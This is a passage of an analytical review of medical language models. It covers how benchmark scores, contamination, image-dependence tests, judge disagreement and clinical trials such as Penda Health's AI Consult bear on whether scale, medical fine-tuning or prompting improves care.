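| m1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.598 | +9.6% | 0.391 | −3.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.584 | +6.9% | 0.410 | +1.5% |
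| Med42-v2 8B | Llama 3 8B | 0.540 | +5.3% | 0.417 | +39.7% |
| Meerkat 8B | Llama 3 8B | 0.554 | +7.9% | 0.379 | +27.0% |
| AdaThink-Med 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.536 | +4.2% | 0.400 | +40.6% |
| AlphaMed 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.590 | +14.7% | 0.371 | +30.4% |
| BioMed-R1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.613 | +19.0% | 0.397 | +39.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.578 | +12.4% | 0.373 | +31.1% |
| UltraMedical 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.579 | +12.4% | 0.409 | +43.6% |
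| MedReason 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.553 | +7.5% | 0.351 | +23.4% |
| MedS³ 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | +13.7% | 0.433 | +52.0% |

MedGemma 4B had the second-largest gain on the exams and by far the largest loss on MR-Bench. Its biggest drop was on procedures, from 0.504 to 0.324. With 1,000 admissions, a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, but the small changes in the two Qwen-based models could be. MedGemma had trained on many exam questions with a single right answer, so it may have lost points by choosing one option where several were correct.

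Ten of these 12 models scored above their base models on MR-Bench, and the nine built on Llama gained between 23% and 52%. The survey's conclusion that exam gains fail to carry over to MR-Bench is therefore too strong. However, the size of the gain did not carry over. Med42-v2 gained only 5% on the exams but 40% on MR-Bench.

The Llama gains are large partly because the Llama models started so low. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.153 on the medication task, where guessing among eight options with one correct answer would score 0.125. HuatuoGPT-o1 shows the effect of the starting point clearly because its developers applied the same training recipe to two base models. The recipe raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 31.1% and that of Qwen2.5 7B by 1.5%, yet the Qwen version still scored higher. The gap between the two models was 0.119 before the training and 0.037 after it. Qwen evidently already had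 much of the ability that Llama gained from the training.

Results also differ between record-based benchmarks. UltraMedical beats Llama 3.1 8B by 43.6% on MR-Bench but scored well below that base model on BRIDGE. MR-Bench provides answer options, which many BRIDGE tasks lack, so a model trained mostly on multiple-choice questions may do well with records only when the questions about them look like those on an exam.

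### Whether scale dominates

Among the five large general models in the survey, GPT-5 scored highest at 0.641, followed by Gemini 3 Pro (0.613), DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.589), Qwen3-Max (0.564) and GPT-4o (0.506). All five beat every small model. The gap was widest on medication, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.550 and the best small model, MedS³, scored 0.287. On procedures, GPT-5 scored 0.738 and the untuned Qwen3-8B scored 0.602.

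The researchers conclude from this that scale and extensive pretraining remain the dominant factors in complex medical reasoning. Their results support choosing a large general model over a small medical one for these two tasks, but they do not separate the effect of size from that of medical training, because every medical model tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters. MedGemma 27B and its base model would have been an obvious pair to add, especially since medical training helped the 27B model more than the 4B version in several other experiments.

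The results also don't separate the effect of size from that of other differences between models. GPT-5 scored 0.135 higher than GPT-4o, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either. Among the small general models, parameter count hardly predicted scores. Gemma 3 4B (0.371) beat Llama 3.1 8B (0.285), and Qwen3 4B Thinking (0.430) came close to Qwen3-8B (0.436).

*CliniBench* (Grundmann, 2026), however, used the same hospital database and found that three encoder-based classifiers consistently predicted patients' discharge diagnoses from their admission notes better than 12 generative language models did. These classifiers, like BERT, assign a probability to each diagnosis on a fixed list. Adding the records of similar patients to the prompt helped the generative models. The classifiers have to learn the task from labelled admissions, so this result is further evidence for training on the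 exact task. The large models might have caught up with the same training, but scale alone does not determine which model performs best on hospital records.

### What a benchmark score predicts

MR-Bench is one benchmark with two tasks, whereas *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) covers 195 tasks. It pools 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 published studies, each of which tested at least three language models on clinical work, and examines how well a model's score on public benchmarks predicted its rank in those studies.

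Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model *i*'s rank on the benchmark and its rank on the clinical task. *ρ* is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose three models rank first, second and third on MedQA, and first, third and second on a clinical task. The squared differences add up to 2, so *ρ* is 0.5.

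MedQA was the best predictor, with an average *ρ* of 0.59. Kim and Yoon also report Kendall's tau, which is easier to turn into a prediction:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

*C* is the number of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order, and *D* is the number that they rank in opposite orders. For MedQA, *τ* was 0.52, which means the two tests agree on 76% of pairs if there are no ties. So a hospital that chooses between two models by MedQA score will pick the better one for a given clinical task about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance.

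The correlation between MedQA scores and clinical performance applies to models like those tested, which ranged from weak open models to GPT-4o. Most pairs of these models have very different scores, which makes it easy to predict which one will do better on clinical tasks. Current frontier models all score above 90% on MedQA, so a lead of one or two points probably predicts much less. The correlation was also weaker for talking to patients, overall management and extracting information from text, which are among the tasks hospitals most want to hand over to models.

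Even 0.59 may be too high an estimate for real care. Kim and Yoon describe the studies as real-world evaluations, but clinical vignettes, quizzes and board examinations supplied 78% of the evaluations, and two-thirds used multiple-choice questions. To some extent, then, the analysis measures how well one exam predicts another. In addition, 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, and Kim and Yoon filled them in with statistical estimates. When they hid some known scores and estimated those, the average error was about two points, so the missing scores are probably the smaller problem.

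A benchmark's subject mattered little. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlated with clinical performance at about 0.54, and scores on HumanEval, a programming test, at about 0.52. MedQA scores therefore seem to predict clinical results largely because they reflect a model's general ability. This fits the weak claim that general progress matters most. It also suggests that an exam gain from medical training alone may predict less clinical improvement than an equal gain from a better general model.

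The survey's results allow a rough check of that suggestion. Across the seven medical models built on Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between exam average and MR-Bench score is 0.11. AdaThink-Med ranks last on the exams but third on MR-Bench, and AlphaMed ranks second on the exams but sixth on MR-Bench. Seven models are far too few for a firm estimate, but a developer choosing between medical versions of one base model should not rely on their exam scores. Kim and Yoon found no substantial advantage for medical models over general ones of similar size, and they suspect that the medical models had overfitted to exam-like training material.

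### Questions a model may have seen before

Contamination means that a model's training text contained the test questions, so that the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and would answer a share *a* of the rest correctly, its score is

$$c+(1-c)\,a$$

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised a fifth of the test would score 68%. The same amount of memorising adds less when true accuracy is higher. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would need to have memorised half of the questions to score 95%. Contamination can therefore distort comparisons between middling models more than it inflates the scores of the best ones.

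Exposure to exam questions during training also distorts some comparisons more than others. A medical model inherits whatever its base model memorised in pretraining, so comparing the two models largely cancels out that effect, but not the effect of any exam questions in the medical training. Training on the official practice portion of a benchmark is legitimate, but it still improves a model more on that exam's style and most common topics than on medicine in general.

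Exam questions that refer to a missing picture can help detect memorisation. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* lists examples from MedQA. In one, an autopsy finds that nerve cells have wasted away in the part of the spinal cord "indicated by the arrow", and the model has to name the symptoms the man would have had, which is impossible to know without the arrow. A model that answers many such questions correctly has probably seen them before. Other questions are still answerable from the text. One refers to a missing chest X-ray of a breathless man but mentions that he takes amiodarone, a heart drug known for scarring the lungs.

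Researchers can also change a question so that a remembered answer no longer works. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". The medical facts stayed the same, but accuracy fell sharply across leading models, in some cases by more than a third. The models may have memorised answers, but the new version may also be harder for anyone, because a person can often pick the best of four options without being sure that the other three are wrong. Doctors would need to take both versions to show how much of the drop is specific to the models.

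### Missing and altered images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) made more such changes to questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) and *JAMA*. Each question had a short case description and one or more medical images, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026, but the figures below are from the 2025 preprint.

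They first removed the images from 743 *NEJM* questions, then from 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. In a further test, they replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that fitted a different option, so that a formerly wrong answer became the right one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | *NEJM*, with image | Without | Image essential, with image | Without | Original image | Replaced image |
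|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 33.7 | 71.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 | 36.7 | 41.7 |

GPT-5's score on the *JAMA* questions fell by less than four points when the images were removed. The small drop is mainly due to a flaw in the benchmark. The written descriptions often give away the diagnosis, so a high score is little evidence that a model can read a scan.

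The results are more troubling for questions that need the image. Four of the models scored between 34% and 38% without seeing it, whereas random guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, as a doctor should. But the prompt required every model to reply with only an answer option, so the others were following instructions when they guessed.

To find out how the models guessed so well, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell as more options changed, reaching exactly 20%, the rate expected by chance, when all four were new. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the odd options were easy to rule out. A model that had memorised only the right answer should still have recognised it among unrelated options, so the clue must have come from the original set of options.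 The models may have remembered the whole set from training, or they may have learned how question writers choose wrong answers, for instance by making them resemble the right one.

Evidence that the order of the answer options matters is weaker. Shuffling them lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions. With images, GPT-5 answered eight more questions correctly after the shuffle. Both changes could be due to chance.

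When the image changed, four of the five models lost 24 to 34 points. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models rely on learned links between pictures and answers. They concede that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Without doctors' scores on the altered questions, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop this explains. The models still got about half of the altered questions right, so they were not ignoring the images entirely.

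Gu and colleagues also read the models' explanations. For some correct answers, the models described features that were not in the image, and they sometimes described an image they had never received. When a model misread an image at the start, it usually built its later reasoning on that mistake. A doctor who checks an answer by reading the explanation could therefore be reassured by invented evidence. The preprint gives examples of these failures but does not report how often they occurred.

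In the preprint, GPT-5's gains on exam questions did not carry over to writing reports on real chest X-rays. Its accuracy with images was 14 points higher than GPT-4o's on the *NEJM* questions and 17 points higher on the *JAMA* ones. But on a combined measure comparing the models' X-ray reports with the radiologists' own, GPT-5 scored slightly lower, at 0.628 against 0.670. MedVersa, a specialised medical model, scored 1.103. It had probably learned the style and typical findings of such reports in training, which again suggests that training on the task helps more than general ability.

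Newer models still have this problem. Mercor (2026), a company that sells expert-written data to AI developers, described a patient with a rash and fatigue who had been hiking in a rural area. These details suggest Lyme disease, but the photograph did not show its typical bull's-eye rash, and the correct treatment was cephalexin, an antibiotic for ordinary skin infections. Every model recommended doxycycline, the usual drug for Lyme disease. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 noted that the bull's-eye pattern was missing but still recommended doxycycline. Mercor chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

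### Cases that unfold in stages

Exam questions also supply all the relevant findings at once. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, Rao and colleagues gave 21 general models 29 published cases in stages. Each model first received the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then the physical examination findings, and then the laboratory results. At each stage it had to do what a doctor would do next, and medical students graded the answers.

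*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis in more than 90% of cases once it had all the information. But every model failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis, the early list of diseases that could explain the symptoms. Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, gives failure rates of 80% to 100% for the differential diagnosis and 9% to 39% for the final one. By Patel's figures, the models got the final diagnosis right 61% to 91% of the time, so the release's figure of more than 90% can hold only for the best models.

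The failure rate above 80% may exaggerate the models' weakness, because it depends on whether a list that misses one disease counts as a failure. Chai and Zomorrodi, who gave partial credit, measured 71% for GPT-4o on a similar task. However, the models received the next set of findings even if their first list was wrong. In a clinic, a doctor who never thinks of a disease may not order the test that would reveal it, so the accuracy of the final diagnoses overstates what the models could do alone.

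Rao and colleagues combined the stages into a single score, PrIME-LLM, which is lower for models whose performance is uneven across stages. Newer models generally scored higher, but the range was narrow for models so far apart in age and ability, from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. This suggests that general progress in language models has only slowly improved their performance in the early stages of diagnosis. The study included no medical models, so it can't show whether medical training would help more.

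*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager et al., 2024) tested the open models of the time on 2,400 real hospital cases from the MIMIC records, each involving one of four common abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis. The models started with the patient's history and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans before making a diagnosis. They were significantly less accurate than physicians and often departed from treatment guidelines. Their diagnoses could also change with the order of the findings.

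Those models are long out of date, but the test is still in use. The leaderboard *MIMIC Clinical Decision Making* lists current scores for two versions of it, one in which the model has to ask for information and one in which it receives everything at the start. Comparing a model's two scores measures how much accuracy it loses when it must choose which diagnostic tests to order.

### The same answers under two judges

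MR-Bench has fixed answers, whereas HealthBench scores depend on the judge. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* compared two judges on the same set of Qwen2.5 7B answers to 500 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1, the official judge, gave an average score of 0.247, while GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model from the same company, gave 0.420. Repeated runs of either judge varied by only about 0.016, so chance does not explain the difference.

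One conversation shows where such a gap comes from. A user asks what the evidence is for taking massive doses of vitamins to regrow hair. Qwen2.5 7B warned against it, named several vitamins and mentioned other causes of hair loss, but it did not ask the user anything. The judges disagreed on four of the 17 criteria:

| Criterion | Points | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not ask the user for clarification | −9 | Met | Not met |
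| Clarifies which vitamins the user means | 7 | Not met | Met |
| Advises that large doses are unproven without a deficiency | 6 | Not met | Met |
| Advises that supplements may delay finding the cause | 4 | Not met | Met |

GPT-4.1 mini made a mistake on the first criterion. Its explanation was correct that the answer contained no request for clarification, but it did not apply the penalty. The wording of the second criterion is ambiguous. GPT-4.1 mini accepted a list of vitamins as clarification, while GPT-4.1 required a question to the user. On the last two criteria, GPT-4.1 mini gave credit for points that the answer only implied. The four disagreements are worth 26 of 75 possible points, or 0.35 on HealthBench's scale.

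A lenient judge probably raises some models' scores more than others, which distorts comparisons between them. A strict judge favours models that spell everything out, as happens in NOHARM's grading. Medical training often changes how fully a model answers, so the measured gain in a matched pair could depend on the judge as well as the training. A developer who wants to know whether medical training improved a model's open answers should have at least two judges grade both models, and trust the result only if the judges agree on which model is better.

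## Evidence from use by patients and clinicians

The exam question about the man with painful urination includes his travel history, a urine test and a negative culture. At home, the same man might type only that it burns when he urinates and ask whether he should drink more water. A benchmark fixes what the model receives and ends when the model has answered, so it cannot measure what people leave out, whether they follow the advice or whether they recover.

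Few studies of people using language models follow patients to find out whether they get better. The easiest studies to run give members of the public invented cases, so nobody is at risk. Trials with physicians usually use written cases too, and grade the physicians' answers. In working clinics, researchers can track process measures, such as the number of errors in the notes or warnings that clinicians ignored.

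### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right next step for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

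The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, read one or two cases as though the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five next steps and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

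The researchers also gave the full text of each case directly to the models. The table shows, in per cent, how often a relevant condition appeared in the answers each model gave alone, in its conversations with users and in the users' final answers. The last two columns show how often the model and its users each chose the right next step.

| Model | Condition: model alone | Condition: in conversation | Condition: user's answer | Next step: model alone | Next step: user's answer |
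|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | Under 34.5 | 64.7 | Under 44.2 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | Under 34.5 | 48.8 | Under 44.2 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | Under 34.5 | 55.5 | Under 44.2 |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the next step, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so its success rate was at most about 48%.

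The models lost much of their accuracy because users did not tell them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. One person with the symptoms of gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Users also had trouble picking out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the model's list.

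Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. The model told that user to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but the missing detail, which a doctor would have asked about, probably explains part of the difference.

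### Whether the stronger model helped its users more

Which model was stronger depended on the task. GPT-4o alone chose the right next step 16 points more often than Llama 3, but the test statistics imply that all three chatbot groups were within about two points of the control group, so GPT-4o's users gained almost nothing from its advantage. Llama 3 alone was the best at naming conditions, but its users did not name more of them than GPT-4o's users. Command R+ alone was the worst at naming conditions, and its users also named the fewest, although relevant conditions came up most often in its conversations.

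This is the only study here that randomly assigned people to different models, and it found no evidence that a better model produced better decisions. It cannot isolate the effect of size, because the three models come from different companies and one searches the internet. It included no medically tuned model and did not vary the instructions, and all three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer or medically tuned models to score higher on benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users would benefit. Users might benefit more from a model that asks better questions than from one with more medical knowledge.

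Exam questions and simulated patients, two common substitutes for human testing, both predicted the results poorly. The researchers picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and it had difficulty with different cases. Studies with simulated patients, including Seo and colleagues' test of history-taking, may therefore overestimate how well a model would do with real patients.

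However, the participants were not ill. Someone in pain might describe it more fully than a volunteer working from written text, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

### Physicians with GPT-4

Physicians know which details matter, so they should benefit more from a model than patients do. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 American physicians GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources, such as UpToDate and Google. The other half had only the usual resources. Everyone had an hour for up to six cases, which came from real patients and had never been published.

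For each case, the physicians wrote three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored every part of the answer, so sound reasoning earned points even if the final diagnosis was wrong.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). Those using GPT-4 spent 82 seconds less on each case, but this difference could also be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

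GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The gap between GPT-4 and the physicians is hard to interpret because the researchers refined GPT-4's prompt over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own. Some of the gap may be due to prompting and some to physicians rejecting good advice. Scoring may also contribute, since a model can fill in every part of a form in seconds, while a physician with ten minutes per case may leave parts blank. Physicians who used language models at least monthly seemed to gain more (5 points, compared with −0.5 for the others), but both intervals were wide and included zero.

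Goh and colleagues suggest training physicians to write prompts or building tested prompts into the software. Their trial did not vary the prompt, so it does not show whether either would work. A trial could test this by giving every physician GPT-4 and only half of them the researchers' prompt.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a follow-up trial, found a benefit on a different task. In it, 92 physicians answered open questions about how to manage five invented cases, and those with GPT-4 scored roughly 6 points higher than those with only the usual resources. Like the first trial, it measured only the benefit of having a model. Both trials used GPT-4 in its ordinary chat form, so neither size nor medical training can explain why their results differed. Management questions often have several acceptable answers, and a model's list of considerations may be more useful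 there than another guess at the diagnosis.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, researchers took up the suggestion about prompts by giving GPT-4 standing instructions to work with a clinician on a diagnosis. The clinician and the model each assess the case independently, and the model then summarises where they agree and disagree. The journal version describes a randomised trial with 70 clinicians that compared presenting the model's opinion before the clinician's own with presenting it after. An early opinion can bring up a disease that the clinician would have missed, but it can also fix the clinician's attention on a wrong one. The trial does not isolate the effect of the instructions, which would require a group using GPT-4 without them.

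In a 2026 study that DHInsights describes, a newer model working alone outperformed both earlier models and physicians, and it also did well on unedited emergency department records from a Boston hospital. But a more accurate model might not help its users much. In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone scored well above the physicians, yet it barely improved the scores of those who used it.

### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

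Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult to give clinicians feedback without their having to ask for it. Most patients at the clinics see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Whenever the officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, AI Consult sends the record to GPT-4o. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the officer may open, or red for a serious problem. The officer has to acknowledge a red rating before continuing, but still makes every decision.

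Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report on the introduction of an AI decision support tool in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave 57 officers access to the tool, about half of those in each clinic, while 49 worked without it. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579.

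To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing about the tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. Where two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed modestly on whether there was an error (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

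The paper reports relative reductions and the number needed to treat, meaning the number of visits with the tool for each error avoided. If $p_0$ is the error rate without the tool and $p_1$ the rate with it, then

$$\text{RRR}=\frac{p_0-p_1}{p_0},\qquad \text{NNT}=\frac{1}{p_0-p_1},\qquad p_0=\frac{1}{\text{RRR}\times\text{NNT}}$$

Diagnostic errors fell by 16.0% in relative terms, with a number needed to treat of 18.1, which implies that the error rate fell from about 35% to 29%. The last two columns of the table come from the same calculation.

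| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction afterwards | Visits with an error, without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% | 31.8% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 57% | 49% |

All four later reductions were statistically significant, but about half of the visits still had a treatment error. Some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, and an officer who had always asked about allergies would appear to improve just by starting to record the answers. Better record-keeping is most likely to explain the improvement in history-taking, which was the largest. It is a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions, which the physicians also found.

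### How Penda introduced the tool

At first, 35% to 40% of visits by officers with the tool ended with an unresolved red warning. The share was about the same in the control group, where the tool recorded warnings without showing them. From March, respected colleagues explained the tool to officers, and Penda coached officers individually and told them how their response to warnings compared with their peers'. The share then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% in the control group.

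Korom and colleagues conclude that this active support made the tool significantly more effective. That is likely, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. The intervals for the two periods overlap, and the reduction in testing errors was slightly smaller in the later period. During the first month, Penda had also changed the prompts and fixed a delay that made warnings arrive too late. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so the study does suggest that a model's usefulness can depend on the software and training around it.

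Penda reported that prompting mattered. In early testing, the program gave too many red warnings about gaps in a patient's history, which can lead officers to ignore warnings. The developers added worked examples to the prompt so that missing vital signs would still trigger a red warning but most gaps in the history would not. They also included Kenyan guidelines and local disease patterns, and found no need for medical fine-tuning. They preferred a fast model to a slower reasoning model because advice that arrived after the officer had spoken to the patient was hard to act on. These are the developers' judgements from repeated testing, as the study did not compare prompts or models.

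Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.23), and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Such reports also partly measure satisfaction. Patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

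The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. One infant with low oxygen died after the tool had issued red warnings that recommended oxygen, but officers could not reliably see the warnings at the time. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### The trial that followed the patients

A second study at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), was designed to find out whether patients recovered. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, again using GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The team included Penda staff but nobody from OpenAI. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by an expert panel.

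Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjusted estimate equals five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore found no significant benefit, and a large one is unlikely.

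The raw rates favour the control group while the adjusted result favours the tool, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose the tool cuts failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with very ill patients and from 1% to 0.8% at another. If three-quarters of the tool's patients are at the first clinic and three-quarters of the control patients are at the second, the overall failure rate is 2.45% with the tool and 1.75% without it, even though the tool reduces failures at both clinics.

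In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan when the officer had the tool, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But the tool did not significantly change antibiotic use in patients with fever, malaria prescriptions, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, more than the $0.04 that the model cost, though Agweyu and colleagues had not planned this analysis.

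NIHR Birmingham BRC, a British research centre involved in the trial, headlined its announcement *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The text also reports that short-term outcomes did not change significantly. Both statements are accurate, but the second matters more to a clinic that wants healthier patients.

### Why better notes may not mean better health

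Officers often did not fully follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it measured routine use.

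The control group may also have performed better than usual. The trial started in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some control officers had probably used AI Consult before. Korom and colleagues had found that officers with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared, with the share of visits that triggered an initial red warning falling from 45% to 35%. If those habits lasted, they would have made the two groups more alike.

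Another reason is that most primary care patients recover whatever the officer does. With 98% of patients doing well in the control group, even a useful tool can prevent few failures. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

$$n\approx 7.84\times\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

patients. If the tool reduced treatment failures by 16%, the same proportion as diagnostic errors in the earlier study, the rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.68%. Detecting that would take about 28,000 patients per group, six times as many as the trial had, and more still because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial of rarer events, such as deaths and hospital stays, would need over 100,000 patients.

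### Chatbots and assistants in hospitals

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist appointment, suggests diagnoses and tests, and writes a report for the specialist. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA on their own, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it.

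Results with and without staff help did not differ significantly. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot can work on its own. That is encouraging after the poor results with the British participants, but PreA's task was narrower. It led the interview and a specialist received its conclusions, so patients did not have to decide what to mention or which diagnosis to believe.

Tao and colleagues also found that a program could barely distinguish the specialists' notes on patients who had used PreA from their notes on those who had not. They regard this as a sign that the specialists were not simply copying PreA's report, but it could equally mean that the report had little influence on the notes. The comparison is relevant to how a hospital should organise work around a chatbot, but it does not test the effects of the model's size, medical training or prompts.

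Other hospital studies measure only whether staff use a model. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that runs the general model Qwen3-235B with retrieval on a European hospital's own machines. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it, about 17 each. After the hospital opened it to everyone, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in five months, or about three per user per month. The physicians in the pilot were probably more enthusiastic than the average employee. The study shows that a hospital can run a large general model without sending records elsewhere, but it did not measure errors or patients' health.

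### No trial has isolated size, medical training or prompting

None of these trials compares a larger and a smaller model from one family, a medical model and its base model, or two prompts for the same model, so they cannot show whether scale, medical fine-tuning or prompting improves care most. The two Penda studies and the physician trials all used general models. They show that a well-prompted general model can improve some clinical work, but they did not test whether a medical model would have done better. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems, general or specialised, improves patients' outcomes.

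A trial comparing the effects of two models on patient outcomes would have to be very large, because the difference between two useful models is probably smaller than the difference between using a model and using none. If one model reduced treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.68% and the other only to 1.84%, the trial would need roughly 100,000 patients per group to detect the difference.

Process measures make such a comparison practical. AI Consult can run on any model, and its silent mode records warnings without showing them. A clinic could run Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B silently on the same visits and have physicians judge which warnings were right. It could then randomly assign officers to one model or the other, with the same prompt, and count errors as Korom and colleagues did. Detecting a fall in diagnostic errors from 29% to 26% would take about 3,500 rated visits per model, before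 allowing for similarities among patients of the same officer. The total of about 7,000 is somewhat more than the 5,666 visits that physicians rated in the earlier study.
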